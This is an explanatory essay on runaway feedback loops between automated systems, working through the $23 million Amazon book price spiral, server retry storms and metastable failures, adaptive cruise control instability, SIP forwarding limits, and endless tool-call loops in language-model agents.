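# What runaway loops between automated systems have in common

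## What counts as a runaway loop between automated systems

A runaway loop arises when two or more automated systems react to each other's outputs until prices, messages, noise or load exceed anything their operators wanted. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each used a program that set the price of the same out-of-print biology book as a fixed multiple of the other seller's price. The two prices rose day after day until one copy was listed at more than $23 million, as Eisen recorded in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). In the summer of 2024, driverless Waymo taxis woke San Francisco residents for weeks by honking at each other in a parking lot. According to NBC Bay Area, Waymo said the cars did not recognise each other as Waymos, so each honked as it would to alert a human driver.

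In both stories, the trouble appeared only when the automated systems interacted with each other. Neither involved a malfunction in the usual sense. The booksellers' programs multiplied correctly, and Waymo told Gizmodo that its horn feature, which it had added to prevent low-speed collisions, was working well in the city.

### The conditions

A runaway loop needs at least two automated systems, a path from each one's output to the other's input, and activity that grows or persists beyond what any operator wanted. An operator is the person or organisation that runs one of the systems. A system is automated if it turns inputs into outputs without a person deciding each time. It doesn't have to learn or contain AI. One of the booksellers' programs, for example, did little more than one multiplication a day.

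The closed-path condition needs the most care. Suppose system A outputs *x*. System B reads *x* and outputs *y* = *g*(*x*), then A reads *y* and outputs *f*(*y*). One full round turns *x* into *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the path is closed only if both *f* and *g* vary with their inputs. A program that receives a message and ignores it breaks the path. The medium can be a web page, a queue of requests or the space between two cars. With more than two systems, the path may run through several of them before it returns.

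One test for a runaway loop, at least in a thought experiment, is whether the activity would stop if one system's input were held at an ordinary value. If someone had fixed the price that one bookseller's program read from the other, its own price would have stopped changing, and the other seller's price would have settled one step later. If the activity would continue anyway, its cause lies outside the loop.

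The test is harder to apply to the robotaxis. A honk matters only if another car reacts to it, so horns alone do not close the path, but movement probably does. Waymo told Gizmodo that its cars honk when others get too close while reversing towards them, and The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024) describes cars that shuffled backward at the mere sight of another Waymo. One car's position changes the next car's movement, which changes the positions the first car has to deal with, and the honking is a by-product. This reading combines two press accounts and is weaker evidence than Eisen's record of the prices.

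The words "beyond what any operator wanted" exclude a good deal of useful engineering. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved by playing against itself, and that steady escalation of skill was the purpose. The words also exclude some behaviour that does not benefit the public. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes pricing algorithms in the German petrol market that appear to have learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense. The petrol sellers had every reason to be content with those prices, whereas no bookseller gains from a price that nobody will pay, so the petrol case is collusion, a matter for competition law, rather than a runaway loop.

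### Feedback, triggers and sustaining effects

Feedback means that a system's output comes back as part of its input. It can damp changes or amplify them. A thermostat damps changes in temperature by turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. When a microphone is placed in front of its own loudspeaker, the sound is amplified with every pass. Pairs of automated systems can do either. If two pricing programs take turns moving their prices halfway towards each other, a gap of $10 shrinks to $5 and then to $2.50, and both prices settle. Sometimes the outcome depends on the starting point. Hammond and colleagues cite a demonstration by Fort (2023), who placed GPT-4 with vision and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a loop and found the outputs stable for some initial inputs and unstable for others.

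Engineers who run large computer networks have the most exact vocabulary for what starts a loop and what keeps it going. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a common framework for outages that look different on the surface. A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its original cause has gone. The trigger is the event that starts the overload, and the sustaining effect is the feedback that keeps it going.

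The standard example is the retry storm, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) treats in detail. A client program sends a request to a server and, if no answer comes within a set time, sends it again. This works well for brief faults. But suppose, for illustration, that a server can answer 100 requests a second, and that its clients need 80 answers a second and try each request up to three times. A short surge fills the server's queue, so answers arrive after the clients have stopped waiting. The clients try again, and the server now receives 240 requests a second. Even after the surge ends, the queue stays full and the server does almost no useful work, because it is processing requests that have already timed out.

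In this example the surge is the trigger and the retries are the sustaining effect. Brooker (2021) quotes the view of Bronson and colleagues that the root cause is the sustaining feedback loop, since many different triggers can lead to the same failed state. An operator who removes one trigger leaves the system open to the others. Accounts of incidents tend to dwell on whatever happened first, so readers can mistake the trigger for the root cause.

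A system's counterparty is the other automated system in the loop. For the client programs it is the server, and for a Waymo car it is the Waymo beside it. A bystander runs none of the systems but notices or suffers the effects. Examples are Randol White, who lives next to the parking lot and spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), and the member of Eisen's laboratory who wanted to buy a book.

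### Similar patterns that fail a condition

Several other kinds of automated trouble resemble runaway loops, and loose accounts often run them together.

In a one-way cascade, errors grow as they pass from system to system but never return to an earlier one. To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Although one model did all the rewriting, the experiment represents a chain of news sites that paraphrase one another. The chain is not a closed path because the first site does not use what the eighth publishes. The path would close if the first site began to draw on the eighth.

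A deadlock has the closed path of a runaway loop but no continuing activity. If two delivery robots meet in a corridor and each has a rule to wait until the other has passed, both will wait indefinitely. Each robot's stillness keeps the other still, but nothing grows or keeps happening. The Waymo parking lot came close to this. The Star reported that dozens of cars set off for the exit together around two in the morning and jammed. This would have been a plain deadlock if the cars had then stayed silent, but their noise woke the neighbours.

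A single program that repeats the same step forever does not meet the condition that two systems be involved. Hammond and colleagues mention a simple agent that gets stuck under certain environmental conditions. A developer can find such a fault by testing the program alone, whereas testing one bookseller's pricing rule against ordinary prices would have shown nothing wrong.

Arms races are harder to separate from runaway loops because the two sides do respond to each other, often for years. A spammer misspells words to get past a filter, the filter's designers adjust it, and the spammer finds new spellings. But the automated systems affect each other only through human decisions, and at each round somebody wants the next step and chooses it. If both sides handed the redesign to software that retrained itself without review, the systems would respond to each other without those decisions,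 and whether the arms race counted as a runaway loop would depend on whether the escalation still suited anyone.

Last, many systems may do the same thing at once because they all read one signal. Hammond and colleagues give the example of trading programs that all sell together because they rely on highly correlated information. This can do great harm even if no program reacts to another, in which case there is no closed path. But if the selling moves the price that the programs read, each program's output affects the others' inputs, and the system is a loop. Real cases may well contain both, so the thought experiment of freezing one input is more useful than a label.

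### Two borderline cases

Some exchanges repeat indefinitely without growing. Two automatic email responders that answer each other once a minute will send as many messages in the tenth hour as in the first. Such an exchange counts as a runaway loop if its operators did not want it to go on, because the harm often comes from how long it lasts. In the retry storm, the load soon reaches a ceiling because each client gives up after a fixed number of attempts, but the server remains useless for as long as the load stays there. Hammond and colleagues mention a related but harmless case in which bots added to an online forum to enrich the discussion ended up talking to each other and sidelining the human participants. Bots can crowd people out in this way just by continuing to answer each other, even if the traffic does not rise.

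A persistent exchange counts as a runaway loop only if the operators don't want it to continue, and outsiders cannot always tell whether they do. Hammond and colleagues point out that cycles in the behaviour of learning systems need not carry any risk, and plenty of healthy software exchanges messages indefinitely by design, for instance to confirm that a connection is still open.

Loops in which one company owns every part also count, because the three conditions don't involve ownership. Waymo, for example, ran all the cars in its parking lot. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by engineers at a large cloud provider, reports that their safeguards deal with the vast majority of faults, but that in a rare class of failures, retries or the extra work of handling errors stop a system from clearing its backlog. If the definition required separate owners, the recorded cases would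 include no loops with one owner for comparison, and nobody could use them to find out whether separate ownership makes a difference. If loops with one owner start as easily as loops between strangers but end sooner, ownership has more effect on how loops are stopped than on whether they start.

### How current classifications treat feedback loops

Hammond and colleagues sort the risks from interacting AI systems by failure mode and by risk factor. The three failure modes depend on what the systems are meant to achieve. They are miscoordination (systems with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (systems with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (systems cooperate when nobody outside the group wants them to). The seven risk factors describe how these failures come about. One is "destabilising dynamics". Its five instances are, in order, feedback loops, cyclic behaviour, chaos,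 phase transitions (sudden changes in how a whole system behaves) and distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training).

Hammond and colleagues mention the booksellers in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets. Their passage on feedback loops uses the 2010 stock market "flash crash" as its example, then refers back to that footnote for a simpler and more amusing one. The booksellers' case belongs with the dynamics, because the two programs did not cooperate in any useful sense and their prices served neither seller. The scheme allows for this, since Hammond and colleagues regard the risk factors as largely independent of the agents' incentives and do not claim that their categories exclude one another.

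They also emphasize speed, because automated traders act faster than their human overseers can, which leaves people little chance to step in. That is surely right for stock markets, but it does not apply to the booksellers. Their loop took about a day per round and still ran for more than a week, since an operator who is not watching will miss even a slow loop.

A second classification starts from the size of the harm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, examines emergent risks that could affect a large part of society. It defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and cannot be deduced from the single components. The price spiral fits that definition for someone who knows only one of the two pricing rules, but anyone who knows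 both can predict it with a pocket calculator. Neither the book nor the honking is close to being a systemic risk, but small cases are useful to study because the whole mechanism is sometimes visible.

### Five proposed features

Five features are said to recur in runaway loops. They are a hypothesis, and none of them is part of the definition:

1. The loop gain is above one, meaning that each full round multiplies the quantity or the number of messages going round by a factor greater than one.
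2. No system in the loop has an effective bound, that is, a limit on value, count, rate, time or spending that stops it whatever its inputs say.
3. The systems are mutually invisible, in that neither represents the fact that its input comes from a system reacting to its own output.
4. The interaction has no owner, meaning no party that can see both sides of the exchange, is answerable for it and is able to stop it.
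5. Bystanders detect the loop before its operators do.

The booksellers' case fits the list closely, but this is weak support because people would draw up such a list from cases like theirs. Other cases fit less well. A retry storm can keep a server down after the load has stopped growing, which is hard to reconcile with a gain above one, and Waymo could change the software in every car in its lot. The fifth feature differs in kind from the other four because it concerns how people discover a loop. It can explain why a loop lasted but not why it began.

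## Loop gain, or how much each round enlarges the next

Loop gain is the factor by which one full round of a loop multiplies the quantity passing through it. It is the product of the factors for each system in the loop. If one system halves what it receives and the other triples it, the loop gain is 1.5, wherever the round starts.

With a gain of 0.9, a disturbance of $100 shrinks to about $35 after ten rounds and to about $1.50 after forty. Disturbances die out in this way whenever the gain is below one, and control engineers use this fact in a guarantee called the small-gain condition. With a gain of exactly one, a disturbance stays the same size, as it does between two automatic email responders or between servers that answer every error message with another. With a gain above one, it grows geometrically, by a fixed percentage each round, as in a phone network where each call request produces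 several more. This growth ends only when something saturates, such as a server running out of capacity, or when a person intervenes. The gain determines how fast the disturbance grows until then, but not where the growth stops.

Many rules add something as well as multiplying. For these, the loop gain is the change that comes back after one full round, divided by the small change in input that caused it. For a loop that turns *x* into *f*(*g*(*x*)), this is the slope of *g* at *x* times the slope of *f* at *g*(*x*). If both rules only multiply, the result is the same as under the earlier definition. If the gain is negative, a rise comes back as a fall, and whether the swings shrink or grow depends on the gain's absolute value.

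Gain is measured per round, so two loops with the same gain can run at very different speeds if one takes a day to complete a round and the other takes a millisecond.

### The booksellers' arithmetic

The two Amazon sellers of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* were profnath and bordeebook. On the first day, according to Solon (2011), profnath asked $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook asked $2,198,177.95. Eisen, a Berkeley biologist, at first suspected a graduate student's joke, but both sellers had thousands of customer ratings. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices were close to $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart. Later that day, bordeebook's price rose to $3,536,675.57.

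Eisen compared the prices and found that bordeebook's was 1.270589 times profnath's both on the first day and after the jump. A ratio that repeats to six decimal places is hard to explain except by a program. He kept watching and saw that profnath reset its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times the new figure. The pattern held throughout the following week.

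The loop gain is therefore 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Each round raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent, enough to double them about every three days. Eisen followed the page from 8 to 18 April, according to the CNN report reprinted in World Latest News Update's *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011), which allows ten daily rounds. Ten rounds at this gain multiply the starting price of $2.198 million by 10.78, giving about $23.7 million. Without rounding, the result is within $50 of the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93.

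The same calculation, run backwards, puts bordeebook's copy at around $100 about 42 rounds before the first recorded price. If the two programs followed the same rules and updated daily from the start, the loop had been running for about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's laboratory looked for the book.

Eisen thought profnath chose its rule because it had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, since it guaranteed that its copy would always be the more expensive one. Perhaps some buyers would pay extra for a seller with about 125,000 ratings, but he preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not have the book. If an order came in, it would have to buy profnath's copy and send that on, so its price had to cover the purchase and leave a margin.

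*The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) gives a bookseller's view of the same habit. Sellers who know little about a title may price it slightly above the competition to suggest a better copy or a better shop, and some rely on this. That would explain the markup even if bordeebook had the book in stock. Neither Gregory nor Eisen heard from the sellers, so the motives remain guesses, but the multipliers are close to certain.

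The two pricing rules together caused the runaway. The product of their multipliers was above one because profnath's tiny discount did almost nothing to offset bordeebook's large markup. To bring the gain down to one, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by about 21 per cent every day.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's price followed to $134.97. This was again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was still applying its rule. Changing a price does not change the multiplier, so if profnath's program also returned to its old rule, the gain was still 1.2684 and the prices would be back at $2.2 million after only about 41 undisturbed rounds.

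Prices started to climb again, and by 23 April the book stood at $237.19, according to Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. That figure does not fit the earlier pattern, which would have taken bordeebook's copy through roughly $171, $217, $275 and $349 on successive days. One of the sellers may have changed its rule or its timetable, or a third seller's price may have entered the calculation. By the following Tuesday, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, profnath had dropped out. Bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67. As far as these reports show, profnath's departure ended the loop by breaking the feedback path, and nobody corrected the gain.

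### A gain below one can still give an absurd price

Suppose bordeebook had added a flat $10 to profnath's price instead of a percentage. Profnath still charges 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, so a full round turns bordeebook's price *p* into 0.9983*p* + 10. The loop gain is now 0.9983. An extra dollar in the price at the start of a round adds slightly less than a dollar to the price at the end, so the prices must settle.

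The prices settle when another round would leave them unchanged. This happens when *p* = 0.9983*p* + 10, so *p* is 10 ÷ 0.0017, or about $5,882, and profnath's copy is $10 cheaper. That is still more than anyone would pay for the book. In general, a loop with gain *g* that adds an amount *c* in each round settles at *c* ÷ (1 − *g*). When *g* is just below one, this is many times *c*, in this case 588 times. If profnath had undercut by 5 per cent instead of 0.17, the same $10 markup would have led to a price of $200.

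The price would also take years to settle. Starting from $100 and moving once a day, bordeebook's price would reach about $390 after a month and $2,775 after a year. An observer who saw it rise every day would reasonably take it for a runaway. In practice it would be one, because anyone trying to sell the book would lose the sale long before the price settled.

If profnath matched bordeebook's price and bordeebook added its $10, the gain would be one and both prices would rise by $10 a round without limit. A gain of one keeps a disturbance at its original size, but bordeebook would add a new $10 disturbance every round. Prices can spiral downward without any markup. If two sellers each undercut the other by 0.17 per cent, the gain is 0.9966 and their prices fall towards zero. Gregory observed that automatic pricing drives most book prices very low, often to a penny, at which point the seller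 makes money from the shipping charge.

So a gain below one guarantees that prices eventually settle. Whether they settle at a sensible level depends on the additions and on how far the gain is below one.

### Gain that changes with load

The booksellers' multipliers were the same whether the price was $100 or $10 million. In networks of servers, the gain usually depends on how busy the system is, which is why a retry storm can continue after it stops growing.

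*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* explains this with an application that queries a database and retries failed queries. Its examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook, as Huang, Magnusson and colleagues note in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, a survey of public incident reports. The Coder Cafe's *Metastable Failures* sets out the numbers in the retry example. The database can handle 300 queries a second, and retries double the load during a failure. Below 150 new queries a second, the system is stable and recovers from any disruption, because the database can absorb every query and retry. Between 150 and 300, the system works normally but is vulnerable, because a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable state, where it remains overloaded.

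As a simplified example, suppose that the database answers every query in time when the total load is below 300 queries a second and none when it is above 300, and that each failed query is retried once, a second later. Let 200 new queries arrive each second. If a brief surge raises the total to 290, the database answers them all and the load returns to 200. If the surge raises it to 310, all 310 fail and are retried along with the next 200 new queries, for a total of 510. These fail too. The 310 have used up their retry, but the 200 are retried alongside another 200 new queries, so the total is 400 in that second and every second after. The surge is over by then, and the overload consists only of ordinary new queries and their retries. With only 140 new queries a second, a surge to 310 would be followed by totals of 450 and then 280, which the database could answer, ending the overload.

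At 200 new queries a second, then, the loop is stable at two total loads, 200 and 400. Near either load a small disturbance fades, so the gain is below one. Around 300, a handful of extra queries can add some 300 retries, so the gain is far above one. In real systems the gain changes less abruptly, but it is still above one while a retry storm grows and below one once the storm has reached its full size. The failure persists because the gain is below one at 400, so the load stays there even after the cause of the surge is repaired. To bring it down, an operator has to cut new queries below 150 a second or stop the retries.

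Staying below 150 all the time would leave at least half the database idle. An article published by USENIX, an association for research on computer systems, repeats the point from Bronson and colleagues that operators choose to run in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient. The article also mentions a metastable failure at Amazon Web Services that disrupted airlines, payment systems and home appliances for several hours. Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, calls avoiding the vulnerable state a naive remedy and argues that it is sometimes impossible.

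Operators can also raise the gain without knowing it. Brooker's *Metastability and Distributed Systems* describes a team that checks its error rate every week. Adding retries lowers the rate, since most faults are brief and a second attempt succeeds. It also makes it easier for a small outage to turn into a retry storm, but the team can't see that risk in the weekly error rate. In the example above, allowing two retries instead of one would lower the stable limit from 150 queries a second to 100.

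### Predicting stuck states, and proving their absence

The limit of 150 is a worst case simple enough to work out by hand. But a real service has queues, random arrivals and long timeouts, and testing every combination of settings on live machines would take too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* proposes starting with a mathematical model that is quick to run, then running realistic tests only where the model shows danger.

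The model is a Markov chain, which lists the possible states of a system and the rates at which it moves between them. Here a state consists of two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. The engineers draw an arrow from each state towards the most likely next one, and the whole picture takes milliseconds to draw. In their running example, a server handles 10 requests a second and normally receives only 5. Clients give up on an answer after five seconds and retry up to five times, and the queue holds at most 150 requests. The arrows from states with a short queue lead back to an empty queue. When about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting to be retried, the arrows lead towards a full queue instead.

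The engineers then simulated 45 minutes of operation: five at the normal load, ten at 15 requests a second, and thirty at the normal load again. The server never recovered when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35. The difference is probably due to the waiting time. At 10 requests a second, a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as a client waits, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. The longer queue therefore fills up with requests whose senders have already given up. The server's normal load, half its capacity, also mattered. Half was the safe limit when each query had one retry, but with five retries, 5 requests a second can become 30.

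In a third step, the engineers reproduced the failure on real cloud machines running a dummy service. The results broadly matched the simulation, although retries made up a 20 per cent larger share of requests after the surge, a difference the engineers were still investigating. They acknowledge that the earlier steps are of little practical value to service operators until a stress test on the actual system confirms the results.

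Later in 2025, much the same group formalized the method mathematically in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. Roughly, the paper defines a set of states as metastable if the system enters it quickly and takes much longer to leave. A queue without retries has no such sets. If requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them, a full queue always drains in a time proportional to its length, and if they arrive faster, it stays full. This partly explains why classical queueing theory covers so little about metastability.

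With retries, a queue can stay full long after a surge ends. In the main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a timeout of nine seconds and three retries. Arrivals surge to 20 a second for 200 seconds, and the queue is still full 600 seconds after the surge ends. The expected recovery time in the model rises steeply once the queue can grow past about 75 requests. The model can also be used to test remedies, such as cutting the arrival rate to 8 a second, which let the simulated system recover quickly.

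The rule of thumb from the database example would have required a much deeper cut in load. Each request may be tried four times, so the server could handle every attempt only below 2.5 requests a second. Below that load, recovery is certain whatever state the system is in. The Markov model shows how soon recovery is likely at higher loads, which is more useful to an operator who has customers to serve, but its accuracy depends on calibration. In this example, fitting the model to short simulation runs moved the timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54.

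In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that such work concentrates on the symptom, overload. They trace the failure to a cycle of interactions among components that are each stabilising on their own. For example, a client retries to get its request served, and a server works through its queue to empty it, but when the two are connected, each disrupts the other.

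In the retry model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a server can handle 35 requests per time step, 30 new ones arrive, and clients resend unanswered requests every four steps until they get an answer. This leaves room for five retries per step, so the backlog grows if more than five keep arriving. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a large one the backlog grows without limit because the clients never give up. The standard response is to reject some requests, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the problem to the order in which the server handles requests. If it keeps retries in a separate queue and handles new requests first, the failure can disappear even though clients retry as often as before. Making clients wait longer after each retry also eliminates the failure, but answers take longer.

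From this they derive a way to prove that a system will recover. The designer specifies an adversary, the kinds of shock the system must survive, and then shows that the system returns to a good state after any of them. The proof requires the system to hold back interactions that can upset other components until the whole system has settled, and then to carry them out only tentatively. One proof covers every fault that the chosen adversary can set off, including faults nobody has found yet. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used the method to redesign a cluster manager, the program that keeps enough servers running, for a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. In the original incident, the number of active servers had swung up and down instead of getting stuck. This was a metastable failure that a search for overload could miss.

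The proof does not cover shocks outside the specification, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a modest first step. The method also requires a designer who can change how the components schedule their work. That is possible in one company's data centre, but profnath had no control over bordeebook's program.

### Amplification along an open chain

A factor above one at every step is not enough to make a runaway loop. The clearest measurements come from adaptive cruise control, which uses sensors to keep a car a set time behind the one in front. Engineers call a column of cars string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it can grow.

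For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven cars of the 2018 model year from two manufacturers. They drove more than 1,200 miles with each car following a leader that changed speed on a fixed schedule, then fitted a mathematical model to each car's response. All seven were string unstable, meaning that a change in speed can grow as it passes back along a line of such cars, at both the shortest and longest following distances. To check the result on the road, they drove seven identical cars in a line behind a leader travelling at 50 mph, then had the leader slow down by 6 mph. Each car braked harder than the one before. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed of its cruise control, and the system handed control back to the driver.

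If every follower contributed equally, each enlarged the dip by a factor of about 1.23 (the seventh root of 25 ÷ 6). That is close to the booksellers' 1.27, but it is not a loop gain, because the leader does not react to the car at the back. A longer column would have produced a larger dip, but the disturbance would still have passed through each car only once before leaving the column.

The factor also depends on how quickly the disturbance varies. If the leader changes speed and holds the new speed, every follower eventually matches it, so for slow changes the factor is exactly one. But followers can overshoot the new speed before they settle, so a system that looks well behaved in steady driving can still amplify a sudden change.

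*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) had already found one commercial system unstable. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews a series of experiments, including one with five cars in Sweden in 2020 and one with ten in Hungary in 2021, both of which found instability. A 2019 trial on nearly 500 km of public road found that columns longer than three or four cars became too unstable to be safe. One collection of test data indicates that longer following gaps promote stability, but Gunter and colleagues found that the longest settings usually slowed the amplification without ending it.

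Korbmacher and colleagues blame the instability on slow reactions. Manufacturers want a smooth, comfortable ride, so the systems respond gently and late. In one simple model of car-following, a column is string stable only if the time a car takes to adjust its speed is at most half the time gap to the car ahead. A gap of 1.5 seconds would require an adjustment time of 0.75 seconds or less. The Swedish test measured reaction times between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds. Reaction time is not quite the same as adjustment time, but reactions that slow leave little room for stability at ordinary following distances.

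Cars that send each other data about their movements by radio perform much better. In a 2014 comparison by Milanés and Shladover, which Korbmacher and colleagues describe, the same four cars were string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control and string stable when they communicated. A later study found substantial gains even when each car received data only from the one directly ahead. These results don't show that ordinary adaptive cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers amplify disturbances too. Gunter and colleagues leave open whether the commercial systems do better or worse than people.

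On a circular road, the lead car follows the last one, so the cars form a loop. In 2008 Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive round a circular track at an even speed, and a traffic jam formed with no obstacle to cause it. Ten years later Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 vehicles, then switched one of them to automatic control with a long following gap. The stop-and-go waves largely disappeared. The factors by which each car enlarges or shrinks a disturbance multiply together around the ring, so one car that damps it strongly enough can offset the twenty that enlarge it.

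## Missing limits on values, counts and spending

The second proposed feature of runaway loops is the lack of an effective bound, a limit that stops a system regardless of its inputs. If either bookseller's program had a bound, it did not take effect below $23 million. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's price would have settled at about $254, because it was always 1.270589 times profnath's. One operator can therefore contain a loop without knowing that it exists or who else is in it.

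A ceiling or floor limits how high or low an output, such as a price, can go. A count limit restricts how many times something may happen. For example, a hop limit restricts how many times systems may pass a message on, and a turn limit how many steps a program may take on one task. A rate limit restricts how much may happen in a given period. A time limit ends an activity after a set period, and a budget ends it once it has used a set amount of money or computing. A budget would have helped the owners of some AI agents that reportedly ran up a $47,000 bill.

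A limit has to match what the loop increases or prolongs. A hop limit would stop two automatic email responders, but a ceiling on values would not, because each reply is ordinary. A hop limit would not have helped the booksellers, because a price on a web page doesn't record how many rounds produced it. Rate limits do least against a loop that persists without growing, since two responders restricted to one message an hour can go on for years.

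An alert, unlike a bound, only notifies someone of a problem and leaves that person to act. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code whenever a chosen event occurs. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* recommends billing alarms, which notify customers when spending passes a threshold but leave the code running. Lambda can also stop some loops itself and then email the customer, but the email can take up to three and a half hours to arrive. If the email were the only safeguard, a loop with one round a second could complete 12,600 rounds before it arrived.

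### Why operators leave bounds out

Leaving out a limit often seems reasonable at the time. A bookseller who tries a pricing rule on books that cost $20 or $50 will get sensible prices with or without a ceiling. The ceiling matters only at prices the bookseller never expects to see, so ordinary use doesn't reveal that it is missing.

Limits also block some legitimate activity. A seller with a $200 ceiling will eventually underprice a rare book worth $2,000. That loss is easy to notice, whereas a missing ceiling does no harm until a loop forms. Operators who set limits therefore have a reason to set them generously, and a generous limit may allow a lot of damage.

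### A hop limit in internet telephony

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) is a standard for setting up phone calls over the internet. A caller's request travels through servers called proxies, which pass it on towards the person called. A proxy may also fork a request, sending copies to several destinations so that a desk phone and a mobile ring together. To keep requests from circulating forever, each one carries a hop limit called Max-Forwards, which the standard recommends starting at 70. Each proxy lowers this number by one before passing the request on, and proxies don't forward a request whose number has reached zero.

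*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes how a few valid requests can defeat the hop limit. Suppose two proxies have two addresses each, and every address forwards calls to both addresses on the other proxy. A single call becomes two requests at the second proxy, four back at the first, then eight, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the number of requests by four, which is the loop gain. By the time the hop limit runs out, the proxies have handled 2<sup>71</sup> − 1 requests, more than two billion trillion. An attacker could get the same effect with one account on one server, and a careless configuration could produce it by accident.

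Each of those requests obeys the limit, since none travels more than 70 hops. *Problems with Max-Forwards Processing (and Potential Solutions)* (Lawrence, Hawrylyshen and Sparks, 2005) explains that a hop limit also limits the number of messages when each proxy forwards to exactly one destination. When proxies fork a request to several destinations, the hop limit restricts only the depth of the resulting tree, not the number of branches. Similarly, in the retry storm, each client gives up after a fixed number of attempts, but no limit applies to the total number of requests that reach the server.

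Lawrence and colleagues saw the problem at an event where developers test their SIP software together. They connected six proxies, each set to fork requests to the others. Two dropped out within minutes. Two of the remaining four occasionally crashed, but rejoined each time they restarted because the flood of requests was still reaching them. All six had a hop limit of 20, which developers had apparently settled on although no specification called for it. After several hours, the group estimated that the single call would take just under ten days to finish.

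They calculated that it would have taken 3 trillion years with the recommended limit of 70, but fifty more doublings of ten days come to about 30 trillion years. Although this limit is only 3.5 times as high, it allows about a million billion times as many messages.

Sparks and colleagues rejected the obvious fix, a lower hop limit, because legitimate calls might no longer reach their destinations. The 2005 proposal was to divide the remaining hops among the copies, so that a request with 70 hops left would become two requests with about 35 each. This would have limited the total number of messages, but it would also have limited a call to about six hops if every proxy forked in two, or three hops if every proxy forked in three. Lawrence and colleagues expected less trouble in practice, because most networks fork at only one or two proxies.

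The version adopted in 2008 instead requires a proxy to check for loops before it forks a request. The recommended method is for the proxy to add to the request a short code calculated from the information that determined where to send it. If the request comes back and the calculation gives the same code, the proxy rejects it. If the code differs, the request has returned for a new reason, such as a redirected call, and may continue. With this check at both proxies, the example above produces 14 messages.

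The check is much less effective when many addresses take part, because a request can visit all of them before it repeats one. Ten addresses that each forward to all ten can still generate 9,864,100 requests. The 2008 standard therefore adds a second limit, called Max-Breadth, on how many copies of a request may be active at once, with a recommended value of 60. A proxy divides this allowance among the copies it sends and can reuse each share when that copy's branch finishes, so the total number of messages stays the same but they are spread over a longer time. This gives operators a better chance to notice and step in. Sparks and colleagues considered an allowance that proxies could not reuse, which would also have capped the total, but rejected it because they believed it would break existing networks.

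A limit can also fail because one system in the loop resets it. Some intermediaries in phone networks end the incoming request and create a new one on the other side, with a fresh limit of 70 hops. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) reports that this has let loops run without end "numerous times" and has caused service outages. The loops usually started with a misconfiguration. The paper proposes that the intermediary copy the incoming request's hop limit and subtract one.

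Some operators deliberately reset the number to hide how many hops a request has already made. Kaplan and Pascual accept that this conflicts with stopping loops and let administrators choose between the two. They also describe manufacturers' other attempts to detect loops, such as counting how often the same identifier comes back. They call these methods brittle because some requests legitimately pass through the same system more than once and "too many times" is hard to define.

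### Endless loops in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model, carries out whatever action the model requests and sends back the result. The program and the model are automated systems that react to each other's outputs, so an agent that never finishes meets the definition of a runaway loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched public code for such agents.

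Their main example comes from the open-source project bisheng. One of its functions sends a conversation to a model from the company Moonshot and reads a status field in the reply. If the field shows that the model has requested a tool, the function prepares another call. When the tool is a web search, the function adds the model's request and a tool message to the conversation, then sends the longer conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

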